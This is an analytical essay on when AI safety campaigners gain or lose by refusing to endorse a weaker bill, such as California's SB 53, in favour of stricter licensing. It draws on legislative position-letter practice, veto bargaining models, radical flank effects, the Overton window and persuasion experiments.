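# When refusing to endorse a weaker safety measure helps or hurts the cause

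## What it means to withhold support from a weaker measure

Legislators usually offer safety campaigners a compromise instead of the rule they asked for, and the campaigners have to decide whether to back it. A weaker measure is a compromise of this kind, a proposed law, treaty or policy that improves on present rules but falls short of what the campaigners think is needed. Their stronger demand is the rule they want instead of the weaker measure, or after it. Campaigners withhold endorsement when they decline to support the weaker measure, whether by staying silent, setting conditions or openly opposing it. Environmentalists and disarmament campaigners have faced this choice for decades, and advocates of AI regulation now face it too.

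In a hypothetical case, a state legislature is considering a bill to regulate companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The bill would require each company to write and publish a plan for keeping its models safe, but nobody would have to approve the plan. A campaign group has spent two years asking instead for a licensing system, in which a company would need the government's permission before releasing a new model. The bill's sponsor now asks the group for a letter of support.

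### Six answers to the sponsor

The group can endorse the bill without reservation, or it can endorse the bill and say in the same letter that published plans are not enough and that it will push for licensing next year. A legislator who only counts endorsements will not notice the difference. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did roughly the second in 2025. It endorsed SB 53, a California bill close to the invented one, but said such rules would be better made at the federal level, a reservation about who should regulate rather than how strictly.

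A less favourable position is "support if amended", which means the group will back the bill only if the sponsor makes certain changes, such as adding an outside auditor to check each plan. In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) sent a letter of this type about SB 1047, the more demanding bill that came before SB 53. The company promised support if legislators made all its changes and refused it for the existing text. If they made only some, it might or might not support the result. This lets a group decide later, but the sponsor can't tell whether making half the changes will win its support. Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's changes and left out many others. In a letter to the governor that August, Anthropic (2024) placed the new text halfway between the original and its own version, and thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. These letters illustrate conditional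 support well, but Anthropic wanted a narrower bill, with no new state agency and much less enforcement before any harm occurs, whereas a group that wants licences would be asking for a stricter one.

The next option is neutrality, in which the group takes no position, perhaps because it does not want its name on a law it thinks inadequate or the blame if the law fails.

"Support if amended" and "oppose unless amended" are easy to confuse because both come with a list of changes the group wants. If the sponsor refuses those changes, a group that wrote "support if amended" doesn't lobby for or against the bill, while a group that wrote "oppose unless amended" asks legislators to vote against it. A group that opposes the bill outright doesn't list any changes that would win it over.

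Campaigners in California use nearly the same scale. The Climate Center's *Tips for using this bill tracker*, an environmental group's guide for its supporters, lists five positions: support, oppose, support if amended, oppose unless amended, and no position. It has no separate position for endorsing a bill while criticizing it.

### What the legislature writes down

California's committees also record these positions, but in less detail than the groups express them, and each committee has its own rules. Before a hearing, committee staff write an analysis of the bill, and most committees include a list of supporters and opponents. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, lists more than fifty supporters, five opponents and, under a separate heading, four business groups whose position was "oppose unless amended".

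The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee has no such third heading. Its *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition and does not list "support if amended", although staff review those letters and keep them in the bill's file. The Senate Labor and Public Employment Committee's *Letter Policy* has the same effect. The California Senate's *Position Letters*, a housing committee page from May 2020, also had that effect, with staff treating "support if amended" as no position. The Senate Human Services Committee and the Assembly Human Services Committee list neither kind of conditional letter, and the Senate Appropriations Committee lists no positions.

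If the licensing group writes "support if amended" to the Senate's privacy committee, the printed list won't show that it wrote, but if it writes "oppose unless amended", its name will appear beside those of companies that want no rules at all. Its reasons will be in the letter, which few outsiders will read. Under the rules of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, anyone can inspect the bill file, but only by appointment at the committee's office. According to California Insider's *California Lawmakers Reject Lobbying Transparency Bills to Explore Other Options*, two 2026 bills on lobbying transparency, one of which would have made position letters public, missed a deadline without getting a hearing.

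Silence and opposition can also have different procedural effects. In the Assembly Judiciary Committee, a bill without written opposition may go on the consent calendar, a batch of items that members normally vote on without testimony. One letter of opposition can be enough to keep a bill off it. On a contested AI bill, an additional letter hardly matters, since industry groups will already have sent their own.

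### Asking for more, endorsing less, defeating less

Arguments about strategy often fail to distinguish three acts: asking for a stronger measure, declining to endorse a weaker one, and working to defeat the weaker one. The licensing group can call for licences in every speech and still sign the letter supporting published plans. It can also call for licences, decline to sign, and do nothing further, in which case the bill has one fewer endorsement but may lose no votes. Working to defeat the bill takes far more effort, because the group has to lobby wavering members, mobilise its own supporters and, if the bill passes anyway, press for a veto.

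In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the legal scholar Salib (2025) drew a similar line. He criticized three commentators who accepted the need for rules on catastrophic AI risk but objected to the state bills that contained them. They not only preferred a federal law but also backed a ban on state laws, at a time when he saw no prospect of Congress passing its own safety rules.

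Evidence about one of these acts is weak evidence about another. For example, knowing how the public responds to a group that asks for licences is little help in predicting what happens when that group helps to defeat a bill.

### Is the group pivotal?

The case for withholding endorsement depends on whether the group's support could decide if the bill passes, what happens if it fails, how passing it would affect the stronger demand, and what others infer from the refusal.

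A group is pivotal when its choice decides whether the measure passes. A campaign group has no vote, so it is pivotal only if enough legislators, or a governor with a veto, would follow its lead. I would be surprised if that were common. SB 53 cleared the California Senate by 37 to 0, and one fewer supporting group would hardly have changed that count.

<!-- Correction to the paragraph above: "I would be surprising if that were common." should read "That is probably uncommon." -->

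A group that is not pivotal can refuse its support with little risk to the bill, but it also has little leverage. A pivotal group has more leverage, and the sponsor may amend the bill to win its support, but if the sponsor can't, the bill dies. Bargaining models describe when this risk is worth taking. The changes to SB 1047 suggest that outside organizations can influence a bill by setting conditions for their support, though a sponsor probably values the support of a developer willing to break with its industry more than that of a campaign group that everyone expects to want a stronger bill. Vote counts and committee papers help to identify who was pivotal, but they seldom show how a legislator would have voted if a group had sent a different letter.

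### What is the fallback?

The fallback is the set of rules that apply if the proposal fails. In the invented case, it is whatever the companies choose to do, which may be quite a lot. In its letter on SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, Anthropic wrote that it and many other frontier developers already followed the practices the bill would require. If so, the bill adds less than it seems to, at least at first. But Anthropic argued that competition could push companies to cut back their voluntary efforts, and that a legal duty would stop them. The value of the weaker measure is the difference between what the law requires and what companies would do without it, over the years it applies.

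Salib proposed that anyone who rejects a bill in hope of a better one should be able to describe the better law and have grounds to think legislators will offer it. He doubted that his opponents could meet the second condition, and expected the failure of such bills to lead to worse law or none. He also warned against waiting, since language models had gone from curiosities to programming at an elite level in four years. Salib was responding to people who found the state bills badly drafted or wanted federal rules, not to campaigners for stricter rules, but his test also applies to the licensing group and is hard to pass.

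California offers one example of what can happen after a bill fails. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and convened a group of experts. The bill's supporters got a second chance the next year with SB 53, which the committee's staff described as much narrower, with far more lenient penalties. But SB 1047 failed because of a veto, not because advocates refused to support it, so the example doesn't show what a refusal would have done.

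### Foreclosure or stepping stone?

Passing a weaker measure can make the stronger one less likely (foreclosure) or more likely (a stepping stone).

Foreclosure is easiest to see when a law's text requires it. A preemption clause in a national law cancels or bars state or local laws on the same matter. If Congress required published safety plans and barred the states from regulating frontier AI further, the licensing group could no longer pursue licensing through any state legislature. Preemption can also come without federal safety rules. Salib expected none alongside the ban he criticised in June 2025, which would have stopped state AI laws for ten years. State laws can also preempt city and county rules, as SB 53 did with local rules on frontier models.

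A weaker measure can also block a stronger one for political reasons. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the subject, or donors and volunteers may move on. But a modest law can produce officials who know the field and reports that expose what the law fails to cover.

Under the September 2025 text of SB 53, a state department would recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which developers the law covers, and the emergency services office would report each year on serious incidents. Both could supply a case for stricter rules, but the same round of amendments removed independent audits and the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope by regulation. To judge whether a bill makes stricter rules more or less likely, a group has to read it clause by clause, and the political effects still take years to appear. The best evidence on those effects comes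 from experiments that test whether a weak policy lowers support for a strong one, and from the later history of climate laws and arms treaties.

### What do others infer from the refusal?

A group does not control how people interpret its refusal to endorse a bill. A legislator may conclude that the bill is too weak, or that it must be moderate if strict campaigners dislike it. He or she may also decide that the group will never be satisfied and stop offering it anything.

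Some suspicion is reasonable, because opponents of regulation can also argue that a bill doesn't go far enough. In their joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the bill left out small developers whose models might be dangerous. They also objected to steep penalties and asked that companies get at least sixty days to correct violations. A legislator who hears that a bill is too weak has to work out whether the critic would support a stronger one.

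Sociologists call part of this the radical flank effect, meaning the effect that a movement's more radical wing has on its moderate wing. Jo Freeman wrote of a "radical flank" in the women's movement in 1975, and Herbert Haines later coined the full term in work on the American civil rights movement. The effect is positive when the moderates gain, for example because they look reasonable by comparison or because officials grant them concessions to contain the radicals. It is negative when the moderates lose, for example because opponents use the radicals to discredit the whole cause.

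By this definition, an effect is positive when the moderates gain. If the licensing group's refusal makes published plans look mild and so helps the bill pass, the effect is positive even if licensing becomes no more likely. Whether the radicals also gain depends on how the new law affects their own demand.

"Radical" can also describe either a group's agenda, which is what it demands, or its tactics, which are how it presses the demand. The licensing group, which writes polite letters, has a radical agenda and ordinary tactics. People who block a motorway to demand published safety plans are using radical tactics for a moderate agenda. Most research on radical wings concerns tactics such as disruption, so its findings do not apply directly to a group that only declines to sign. Experiments can vary either agenda or tactics while holding the other fixed, but they mostly measure the opinions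 of survey respondents. Histories of real movements include the reactions of officials and donors, but they mix the effects of agenda, tactics and circumstances.

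## Bargaining models: when blocking a partial reform pays

Let W be the value of the weaker measure to the licensing group and S the value of its stronger demand, both measured relative to the fallback. Suppose that withholding endorsement lowers the chance of getting the weaker measure by a and raises the chance of getting the stronger one by b. Refusing therefore loses the group aW and gains it bS, so the group does better by refusing when bS is greater than aW. For example, if the group values licences ten times as much as published plans (W = 1, S = 10) and its refusal lowers the bill's chances by 20 percentage points (a = 0.2), it does better by refusing if that raises the chance of licensing by more than 2 points (b > 0.02).

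No campaigner can estimate the chance of a future licensing law to within 2 points, and a larger S requires even more precision. For someone who puts S at 1,000, b only has to exceed 0.0002, or a fiftieth of a point. Such a low threshold is probably why this reasoning appeals to people who think the stakes are enormous. But it is hard to know even whether b is positive. If published plans would make later licensing more likely, blocking them makes b negative, and refusing is the worse choice however large S is.

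A group that is not pivotal faces the same test with less at stake. Its refusal barely changes either probability, but b/a must still exceed W/S. Bargaining theory can't supply these numbers for a particular bill, but it helps explain why b might be positive.

### Why a bad fallback gives the proposer power

Much of the formal work starts from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). In its model, a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to veto players, the people whose consent it needs. If they reject the offer, a fallback policy takes effect. In lawmaking, a veto player might be the median legislator or a president.

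Suppose policies lie on a line, with the veto player's favourite policy at r and the fallback at s. The veto player accepts anything at least as close to r as the fallback is, so the proposer can move policy as far as 2r − s. With the veto player at 0 and the fallback at +1, a proposer who wants to move down the line can get −1. If the fallback were +4, the proposer could get −4.

Romer and Rosenthal studied school budgets in Oregon, where a school board needed voters' approval to spend more than a statutory amount. Rejecting the board's budget could leave the schools with very little money, so a board could get a larger budget than most voters wanted. The state later changed this fallback, which allowed a test. Before 1987 it was often zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found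 that this "safety net" sharply limited boards' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

For campaigners, this implies that passing a weaker measure can make a stronger one harder to win. The weaker measure improves the fallback, and a legislator who can accept the fallback won't agree to much more.

Even so, nobody in the basic model has a reason to refuse an offer. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, point out that when everyone knows what everyone else wants, the proposer offers exactly what the veto player will accept, and vetoes never happen. They cite David Primo's proof that when the bargaining is repeated, the proposer makes the same offer in every round, so a veto player gains nothing by holding out. For a refusal to win anything in models of this type, someone has to be uncertain about something, or the players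 have to change.

In Cameron's model, Congress doesn't know exactly what the president will sign, so it tries a tough bill and, after a veto, sends one closer to the president's position. A campaign group could gain in the same way by blocking a bill if the sponsor had underestimated how much the group would insist on. But the group can also convey this in a "support if amended" letter, without blocking the bill.

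The fallback may also matter less than this simple model implies. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a proposer who can keep making offers, adjusting each to the law the last vote produced. Under a condition that holds when policy has many dimensions to trade across, she gets her favourite outcome whatever the first fallback was. If a real legislature worked like that, campaigners should care more about who controls the agenda than about whether one weak bill passes.

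### When today's law is tomorrow's fallback

Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, added a second period to Romer and Rosenthal's model. A bill that passes in the first period becomes the fallback in the second, and an election between the two periods may replace the proposer, the veto player or both. They call a proposer a radical if she wants sweeping reform, whatever her tactics.

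A small example in their framework shows when the radical proposer should wait. Lower numbers stand for stricter rules. The fallback is +1, today's veto player is a centrist at 0, and the proposer, who will also propose next time, wants −6. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and their preferred policy. With probability p, the next veto player will be a progressive at −2, and otherwise a conservative at +2.

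The radical can pass −1 now, which is the strictest policy the centrist will accept, or leave the policy at +1 and wait. If she passes −1, a later progressive will accept nothing stricter than −3. If she waits, the same progressive will be unhappier with the existing law and will accept a policy as strict as −5. A conservative won't accept stricter rules in either case.

| | Pass −1 now | Wait at +1 |
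|---|---|---|
| Policy now | −1 (radical's loss: 25) | +1 (loss: 49) |
| Later policy, progressive veto player | −3 (loss: 9) | −5 (loss: 1) |
| Later policy, conservative veto player | −1 (loss: 25) | +1 (loss: 49) |

Let d be the weight of the later period relative to the present. The radical's loss is 25 + d(25 − 16p) if −1 passes and 49 + d(49 − 48p) if she waits. Waiting is therefore better for her only if d(32p − 24) is greater than 24.

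That condition is hard to meet. If the chance p of a progressive is 3/4 or less, she should pass −1 however much she cares about the future. Even if a progressive is certain, the later period has to count for more than three times as much as the present. At p = 0.9 it has to count for more than five times as much, and at p = 0.8 for more than fifteen times as much.

Buisseret and Bernhardt's proposer can also choose an intermediate bill. When a progressive is certain, the radical does best to pass the full −1 until d reaches about 1.7. As d rises further, she should pass weaker and weaker bills, and she should pass nothing only once d reaches 7. A campaign group seems very unlikely to ask a sponsor to weaken a bill so that legislators stay dissatisfied.

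The results depend heavily on the squared losses, which make the radical dislike large swings in policy. If her loss were the distance from −6, waiting would be better than passing −1 at p = 1 once d exceeded 1, and it could be better at any p above one half. If she thought that nothing short of −5 did any good, she would have no reason to accept −1. Much of the disagreement among safety campaigners may be about whether published plans would remove part of the danger or none of it.

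The radical also has to consider a backlash. Suppose a reactionary who wants +6 becomes the proposer and needs the conservative's agreement. The conservative would accept a move from +1 to +3, but would accept a move from −1 all the way to +5, because he or she dislikes −1 more. Buisseret and Bernhardt treat this as another reason to hold back. The prospect of gridlock, however, is a reason to change the law now, while it can still be changed.

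### Why opponents sponsor weak bills

Now suppose the reactionary proposes today and knows that a radical and a progressive will be in charge next time. If the reactionary concedes −1, its loss is 49 now and 81 later. If it stays at +1, its loss is 25 now and 121 later, when the progressive accepts −5. The reactionary is better off conceding once d exceeds 0.6, and a smaller concession leaves it better off at even lower values of d. Companies that expect strict regulation can have the same motive to sponsor a weak law.

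In the example, both sides can gain from a modest bill, so industry support doesn't prove that the bill is a trap, though campaigners often think it does. When d is between 0.6 and 3, the reactionary gains by conceding −1, and the radical also prefers −1 to waiting. Both dislike big swings, so both would rather have a modest law now and a moderately strict one later than nothing now and a very strict one later.

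Buisseret and Bernhardt illustrate the reactionary's reasoning with Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867, in which a Conservative government extended the vote to working-class people. They cite the historian G. D. H. Cole, who argued that the Act effectively put off further reform for nearly twenty years. They illustrate the radical's reasoning with a case from 1969, when left-wing Labour MPs led by Michael Foot helped defeat their own government's plan to weaken the House of Lords. Foot wanted to abolish the chamber and feared that reform would make it more legitimate. Parliament removed most of the hereditary peers thirty years later, in 1999, but has never abolished the Lords. A grassroots coalition used reasoning similar to Foot's when it opposed the 2009 US climate bill.

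### An outside group has fewer levers

Unlike the radical in these examples, a campaign group doesn't write the proposals. If a sponsor has the votes for −1 and intends to pass it, the group's refusal changes neither the law nor the later fallback. To benefit from waiting, the group first has to persuade the sponsor to hold the bill back or the centrist to reject it. Then it needs a sympathetic proposer and a progressive majority when the subject comes up again.

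Buisseret and Bernhardt assume that today's law has no effect on who holds power later. This leaves out something important to campaigners, who spend much of their time trying to change who holds power and might find that a partial victory helps or hurts those efforts. Buisseret and Bernhardt do mention the political scientist Devashree Gupta, who argued in 2009 that incremental gains can make an issue seem less urgent and reduce support for a movement.

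The example also assumes that the centrist considers only today's vote. Suppose instead that the centrist gives the later period a weight of 3 and expects a radical and a progressive to be in charge then. Rejecting today's bill means +1 now but −5 later. To avoid that, the centrist would accept any policy down to about −4.4 today, and the progressive would then refuse to go any further. The radical should ask for a strong bill immediately. A campaign group with good long-term prospects may therefore do better to cite those prospects when arguing for amendments than to let the bill die.

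An outside group has more influence when others need something it can supply. Buisseret and Bernhardt give an example from the American civil rights movement. Derrick Bell, a lawyer for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), advised a Mississippi community whose segregated school the local authorities had closed. Bell warned that the NAACP would support a suit for full desegregation but not one merely to reopen the school. The community then filed one of the state's first desegregation suits. The NAACP could set that condition because the community needed its help to sue. A group that writes a letter on a state AI bill rarely has the same leverage over the bill's sponsor.

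### Threats and commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers can gain by ensuring that backing down would hurt them. If the licensing group publicly promises its members that it will never endorse a bill without outside audits, it would lose members by breaking the promise. A sponsor who needs the group's support then has to add the audits or do without that support. The tactic fails if the sponsor has enough votes anyway or doesn't believe the promise. It also fails if the sponsor needs the support of a company that has promised never to accept audits, in which case there may be no bill.

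Researchers have tested this idea on presidents, who often threaten vetoes before Congress has finished a bill. *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann 2000) compared two extensions of Romer and Rosenthal's model. In one, a threat binds the president because voters punish broken promises. In the other, it only gives Congress information about what the president would sign. The evidence fitted the information model better. Unlike a president, a campaign group cannot veto a bill, so it should expect less from its threats.

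### Refusing to keep the issue or assign blame

Politicians sometimes turn down a compromise because the dispute is useful to them. In *Strategic Disagreement*, Gilmour describes politicians who worry that a compromise will betray loyal supporters, give away an advantage before an election, or make it harder to win the rest of what they want later. He also argues that such disagreement has led to missed opportunities to pass important legislation.

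*The politics of blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2001) models a version of this in which voters watch the bargaining. Congress and the president know each other's preferences, but voters don't know the president's. Congress sometimes writes a bill that it knows the president will veto, because the veto makes the president look extreme. This is wasteful because a different bill could have left both sides better off on policy.

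Congress often seems to pass bills that it expects the president to veto. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, an undated draft, Gilmour examined vetoed bills from six Congresses in which the other party controlled one or both chambers. He used news reports from around the day each bill passed to judge whether observers expected a veto. They thought a veto was certain for 30 bills, and the president had threatened to veto another 17. Only 13 bills passed amid real uncertainty. As a check, he looked at 86 fairly important bills that became law. Observers had thought a veto was certain for none of them, and only one was under a veto threat when it passed. Miscalculation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the vetoes, though this doesn't prove that Congress was trying to make the president take the blame each time.

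A campaign group should therefore ask whether its allies in the legislature want a stronger law or an unresolved dispute. The group may also be tempted to keep the issue unresolved, because doing so attracts members and donations. In Groseclose and McCarty's model, the person who rejects a bill looks extreme, and they found that presidents' approval ratings fell after major vetoes. If the licensing group helps to defeat a popular bill, voters may blame it.

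### What an endorsement tells a legislator

Legislators can't study every bill closely, so they rely on advice from people with known leanings. The political scientist Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker may have good reason to consult a biased adviser. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) explains Calvert's argument that a recommendation against the adviser's bias carries information that a neutral adviser's could not.

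Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a bill would make AI much safer. An easygoing group endorses 90% of the useful bills it sees and 80% of the useless ones, so its endorsement raises the legislator's estimate only to 53%. A demanding group endorses 40% of the useful bills and 5% of the useless ones. Its endorsement raises the estimate to 89%, and its refusal lowers it to 39%. The demanding group's support is valuable because the group often withholds it, but if the group never endorsed anything, the legislator would learn nothing from its refusals.

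Newspaper endorsements provide some evidence for Calvert's argument, although readers choosing a president are quite different from legislators reading letters. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that endorsements moved voters towards the recommended candidate, and that the size of the effect depended on how credible the endorsement was, given the newspaper's bias. In *Surprise me if you can* (2016), Casas, Fawaz and Trindade used daily changes in a betting market during the 2008 and 2012 US presidential campaigns, and found the largest effects from endorsements they classed as both surprising and consistent.

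The signal also depends on what the legislator fears. The licensing group's endorsement will reassure a legislator who fears a weak law, but one who fears excessive regulation may take it as a warning. If the bill needs the second legislator's vote, the group's silence might help. A group can also become too demanding to be useful as an adviser. In the model in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader eventually replaces a well-informed adviser whose bias has grown too large.

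### Companies that regulate themselves first

The fallback can also change without any legislation. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that cut pollution voluntarily to stop consumers from organising for a law. In the 1998 working version, the companies move first. Consumers then decide whether to pay the costs of organising and lobbying, and stay out of politics if the voluntary cuts are large enough. Companies make the cuts only when organising costs are in a middle range, because consumers are no threat if the costs are very high, and keeping them out would require too large a cut if the costs are very low.

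Maxwell and colleagues compared this with releases of seventeen toxic chemicals in the United States, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. They found lower releases in states where a larger share of people belonged to conservation groups, after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself drives membership. Under certain conditions, consumers in the model are also better off with the voluntary cuts than after a costly fight for a law.

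A credible campaign for licences may improve companies' behaviour even if no bill passes, so the licensing group may lose less by refusing than it seems. But the improvement also makes legislators more content with the status quo. In the two-period example, if companies voluntarily moved from +1 to 0, the centrist would have no reason to pass anything, and a later progressive would accept −4 instead of −5. Self-regulation can therefore block the stronger demand just as a weak law can, and companies can reverse it more easily than a law.

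Experiments also support this. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* found that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Refusing to endorse a weak bill doesn't protect a campaign from this effect, because companies can still offer a voluntary programme.

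### Who gains, the moderates or the radicals

The inequality at the start includes only the resulting laws. In a 2002 conference paper on regional nationalist movements, Gupta instead set out four outcomes for a movement's moderate and radical wings.

| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement becomes more radical and drives moderates away (negative flank effect) |
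| **Radicals lose** | The authorities make mild concessions (positive flank effect) | The whole movement grows weaker |

In Gupta's accompanying game, the moderates first decide whether to distance themselves from the radicals, and the authorities then decide whether to make concessions. If the authorities concede, the moderates gain, and the radicals also gain if the moderates stood with them. If the authorities refuse, strong authorities can suppress the whole movement. Weak authorities can't, and the radicals gain, along with any moderates who stood by them.

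The grid helps sort what a refusal might achieve, though this was not a model of endorsements. A refusal that helps the bill pass belongs in the top left cell if published plans lead to licensing, and in the bottom left if they prevent it. If the licensing group's opposition defeats the bill and nothing replaces it, both wings lose. The bill could also fail and frustrated supporters could move from the moderate groups to the licensing group, which would then be larger and richer even though no safety law had passed.

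The outcome also depends on choices that the refusing group doesn't control. A moderate group that wants the bill can tell legislators that it, unlike the licensing group, will accept a reasonable compromise. That may help the bill, but legislators also learn that they can safely ignore the demand for licences.

### What deadlines do to the case for waiting

A coming election strengthens the case for waiting, but waiting still makes sense only if a favourable result is likely. Buisseret and Bernhardt note that a politician may care less about the current term when an election is near, because there will soon be a chance to revise the law. In the example, that means a larger d.

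A deadline set by the danger itself has the opposite effect. Suppose licences are useful only if they arrive before some company builds a model that does irreversible harm, and the chance of that is 10% each year. Licences that arrive in five years are then worth 5.9 instead of 10, and the refusal in the opening example has to raise the chance of getting them by 3.4 percentage points instead of 2. If the yearly risk is 30%, they are worth about 1.7, and the refusal has to add about 12 points. If published plans would lower the yearly risk even slightly, they also leave more time for licensing, which adds to W. If they would not lower it, W is close to zero, and the deadline is a reason to push for licences sooner but not to accept the plans.

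*Political Brinkmanship and Compromise* (Herrera, Macé and Núñez, 2023) models two parties who bargain knowing that each failure to agree carries a small chance of a crisis worse than both the status quo and any possible deal. This threat makes the parties willing to agree in more situations, but it also makes a crisis more likely, and when gridlock is severe it leaves them worse off overall. Some campaigners might hope that time pressure will force legislators to offer more, but for a safety group, the crisis could be the accident it wants to prevent.

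## The Overton window: do strong demands make weaker ones look reasonable?

Most bargaining models treat what voters and legislators want as fixed. Campaigners often defend a strong demand by arguing that it changes what people want, or at least what they consider moderate. They usually appeal to the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without losing office over them. If they are right, the licensing group's demand could help published safety plans pass even though the group won't endorse them.

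### From persuasion to provocation

Joseph Overton developed the idea of the Overton window in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) recounts that he wanted to show potential donors how an organisation that neither takes part in elections nor votes on bills could still influence policy. His brochure had a cardboard slider, according to Pulse Uganda's *How the politically unthinkable can become mainstream* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article. The brochure listed policies on one issue, from least to most government intervention, and moving the slider changed which of them were shown as politically possible. Overton died in 2003, and his colleagues then named the window after him.

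In the Mackinac Center's first essay on the subject for general readers, Russell (2006) explained that politicians who stray too far from their voters' ideas lose elections, so they rarely try. Overton therefore thought that a think tank should try to change the political climate through research and education instead of pressing lawmakers to adopt particular policies. His usual example was schooling in Michigan, where no politician in the 1980s could seriously consider charter schools. Supporting charter schools became safe as people learned about alternatives that had worked elsewhere. The Center still says that politicians follow more than they lead, and it attributes most movement of the window to slow changes in social norms.

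On this account, a group that wants licences should persuade people that licences are a good idea. The account doesn't cover whether demanding licences makes published plans look mild.

That claim came later. A May 2006 post on Daily Kos, a left-wing American blog, argued that Republicans deliberately introduced radical ideas and put up with the initial criticism because ideas previously seen as radical then became "moderate by comparison". The post quoted at length from Joshua Treviño, a Republican operative who had set out the stages an idea passes through: unthinkable, radical, acceptable, sensible, popular and finally policy. Treviño told the blogger that this reading was mostly right, but that the method created political possibilities and didn't by itself win elections or pass legislation. Joseph Lehman, the Mackinac Center's president, compared the window to gravity, which explains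 why things fall but doesn't justify dropping an anvil on someone.

Slow Boring's *The myth of the Overton Window*, a newsletter essay from early in Joe Biden's presidency, calls the later version of Overton's idea a "mutant strain". In Overton's version, campaigners want their demand enacted and argue that it is good. In the later version, the demand doesn't have to make sense, because it is only meant to make something else look better. The essay still accepts that this effect happens. Biden's 2020 health plan would have looked aggressively liberal in 2012, but seemed fairly moderate after Bernie Sanders had campaigned for single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone. Sanders may have made Biden's plan look mild, or he may have convinced people that the government should do more. We can't tell which from one campaign, but experiments can test the two explanations separately.

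### Contrast

People often judge something by where it falls in the range they have in mind. Suppose a voter knows of three ways to deal with frontier AI: no rules (0 on a scale of strictness), a voluntary industry code (2) and published safety plans (4). Published plans are the strictest of the three. If the voter then hears about licensing (8), published plans move to the middle of the range. A voter who identifies as a moderate may now feel closer to published plans, even though their own opinion hasn't changed.

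Six American survey experiments published in 2017 tested this. Respondents considered a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and some also saw a more extreme policy on one side or, in the last study, on both. Adding an extreme liberal policy made the moderate liberal one look more centrist and increased support for it, and extreme conservative policies did the same for moderate conservative ones. The extremes had no detectable effect on respondents' own issue positions, so the moderate policies seem to have gained support because people saw them differently, as the later version of the Overton window predicts.

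This is the best direct evidence for contrast, but it comes from surveys in which the extreme policy was just one more item. In a legislature, a particular group demands licences, and opponents attack both the group and the demand. The effect also varied in size between samples, perhaps because the paid online workers in some of them read more carefully. A legislator who has studied a bill for months may be harder to influence this way than a survey respondent who is new to the issue.

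### The compromise effect

Buyers who are unsure often choose the middle option, a tendency called the compromise effect. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered people a choice between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and people chose them equally often. When they offered another group a third camera at about $470, 57% chose the middle one and 22% the cheapest. The compromise effect differs from contrast because people may see each option accurately and still pick the middle one, which is easy to justify.

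In 1997, Kaisa Herne looked for the same pattern in policy choices and found that adding options could reverse people's preferences between government programmes. She presented each programme as a set of numbers on several dimensions, though, so it is unclear how far the result extends to issues people already have opinions about.

In the camera experiment, people could buy the expensive camera. A legislator voting on the published-plans bill can normally choose only between that bill and the fallback, not licensing. The effect should be stronger when licensing is a real option, for example in a rival bill that might pass.

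The compromise effect can also hurt the stronger demand. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, a forum post, describes how someone can push a position out of the debate by inventing a more moderate one that makes it look radical. A worried legislator choosing between licences and no rules may choose licences, but a proposal for published plans adds a comfortable middle option. The licensing group can't prevent this by refusing to endorse the plans, because the proposal does the damage simply by being available.

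### Door in the face

The door-in-the-face technique is to make a request so large that the other person refuses, then make a smaller one. In the original study, *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975), researchers asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. Nobody agreed. The researchers then asked for two hours' help with a trip to the zoo, and half the students agreed, compared with 17% of those asked only about the zoo.

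A second experiment tested why. When the same person made both requests, about 56% agreed to the smaller one. When a different person made the smaller request, only about 11% agreed, fewer than the 32% who agreed when nobody had asked for anything larger. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that people felt they should make a concession because the requester had made one. If the smaller request had only seemed more reasonable by contrast with the larger one, it shouldn't have mattered who made it.

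Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the study in 2021 and found similar rates of agreement. Their article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, describes this as a sign that some classic findings last across decades and cultures. But the average effect is smaller than the original one. The meta-analysis *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found a correlation of 0.14 between the technique and verbal agreement, across 89 comparisons, and 0.08 between the technique and actual behaviour, across 53. If half of all the people asked agree, 0.14 means roughly 57% agreement with the technique and 43% without it, and 0.08 means 54% and 46%. An earlier meta-analysis with fewer comparisons found no significant effect on behaviour.

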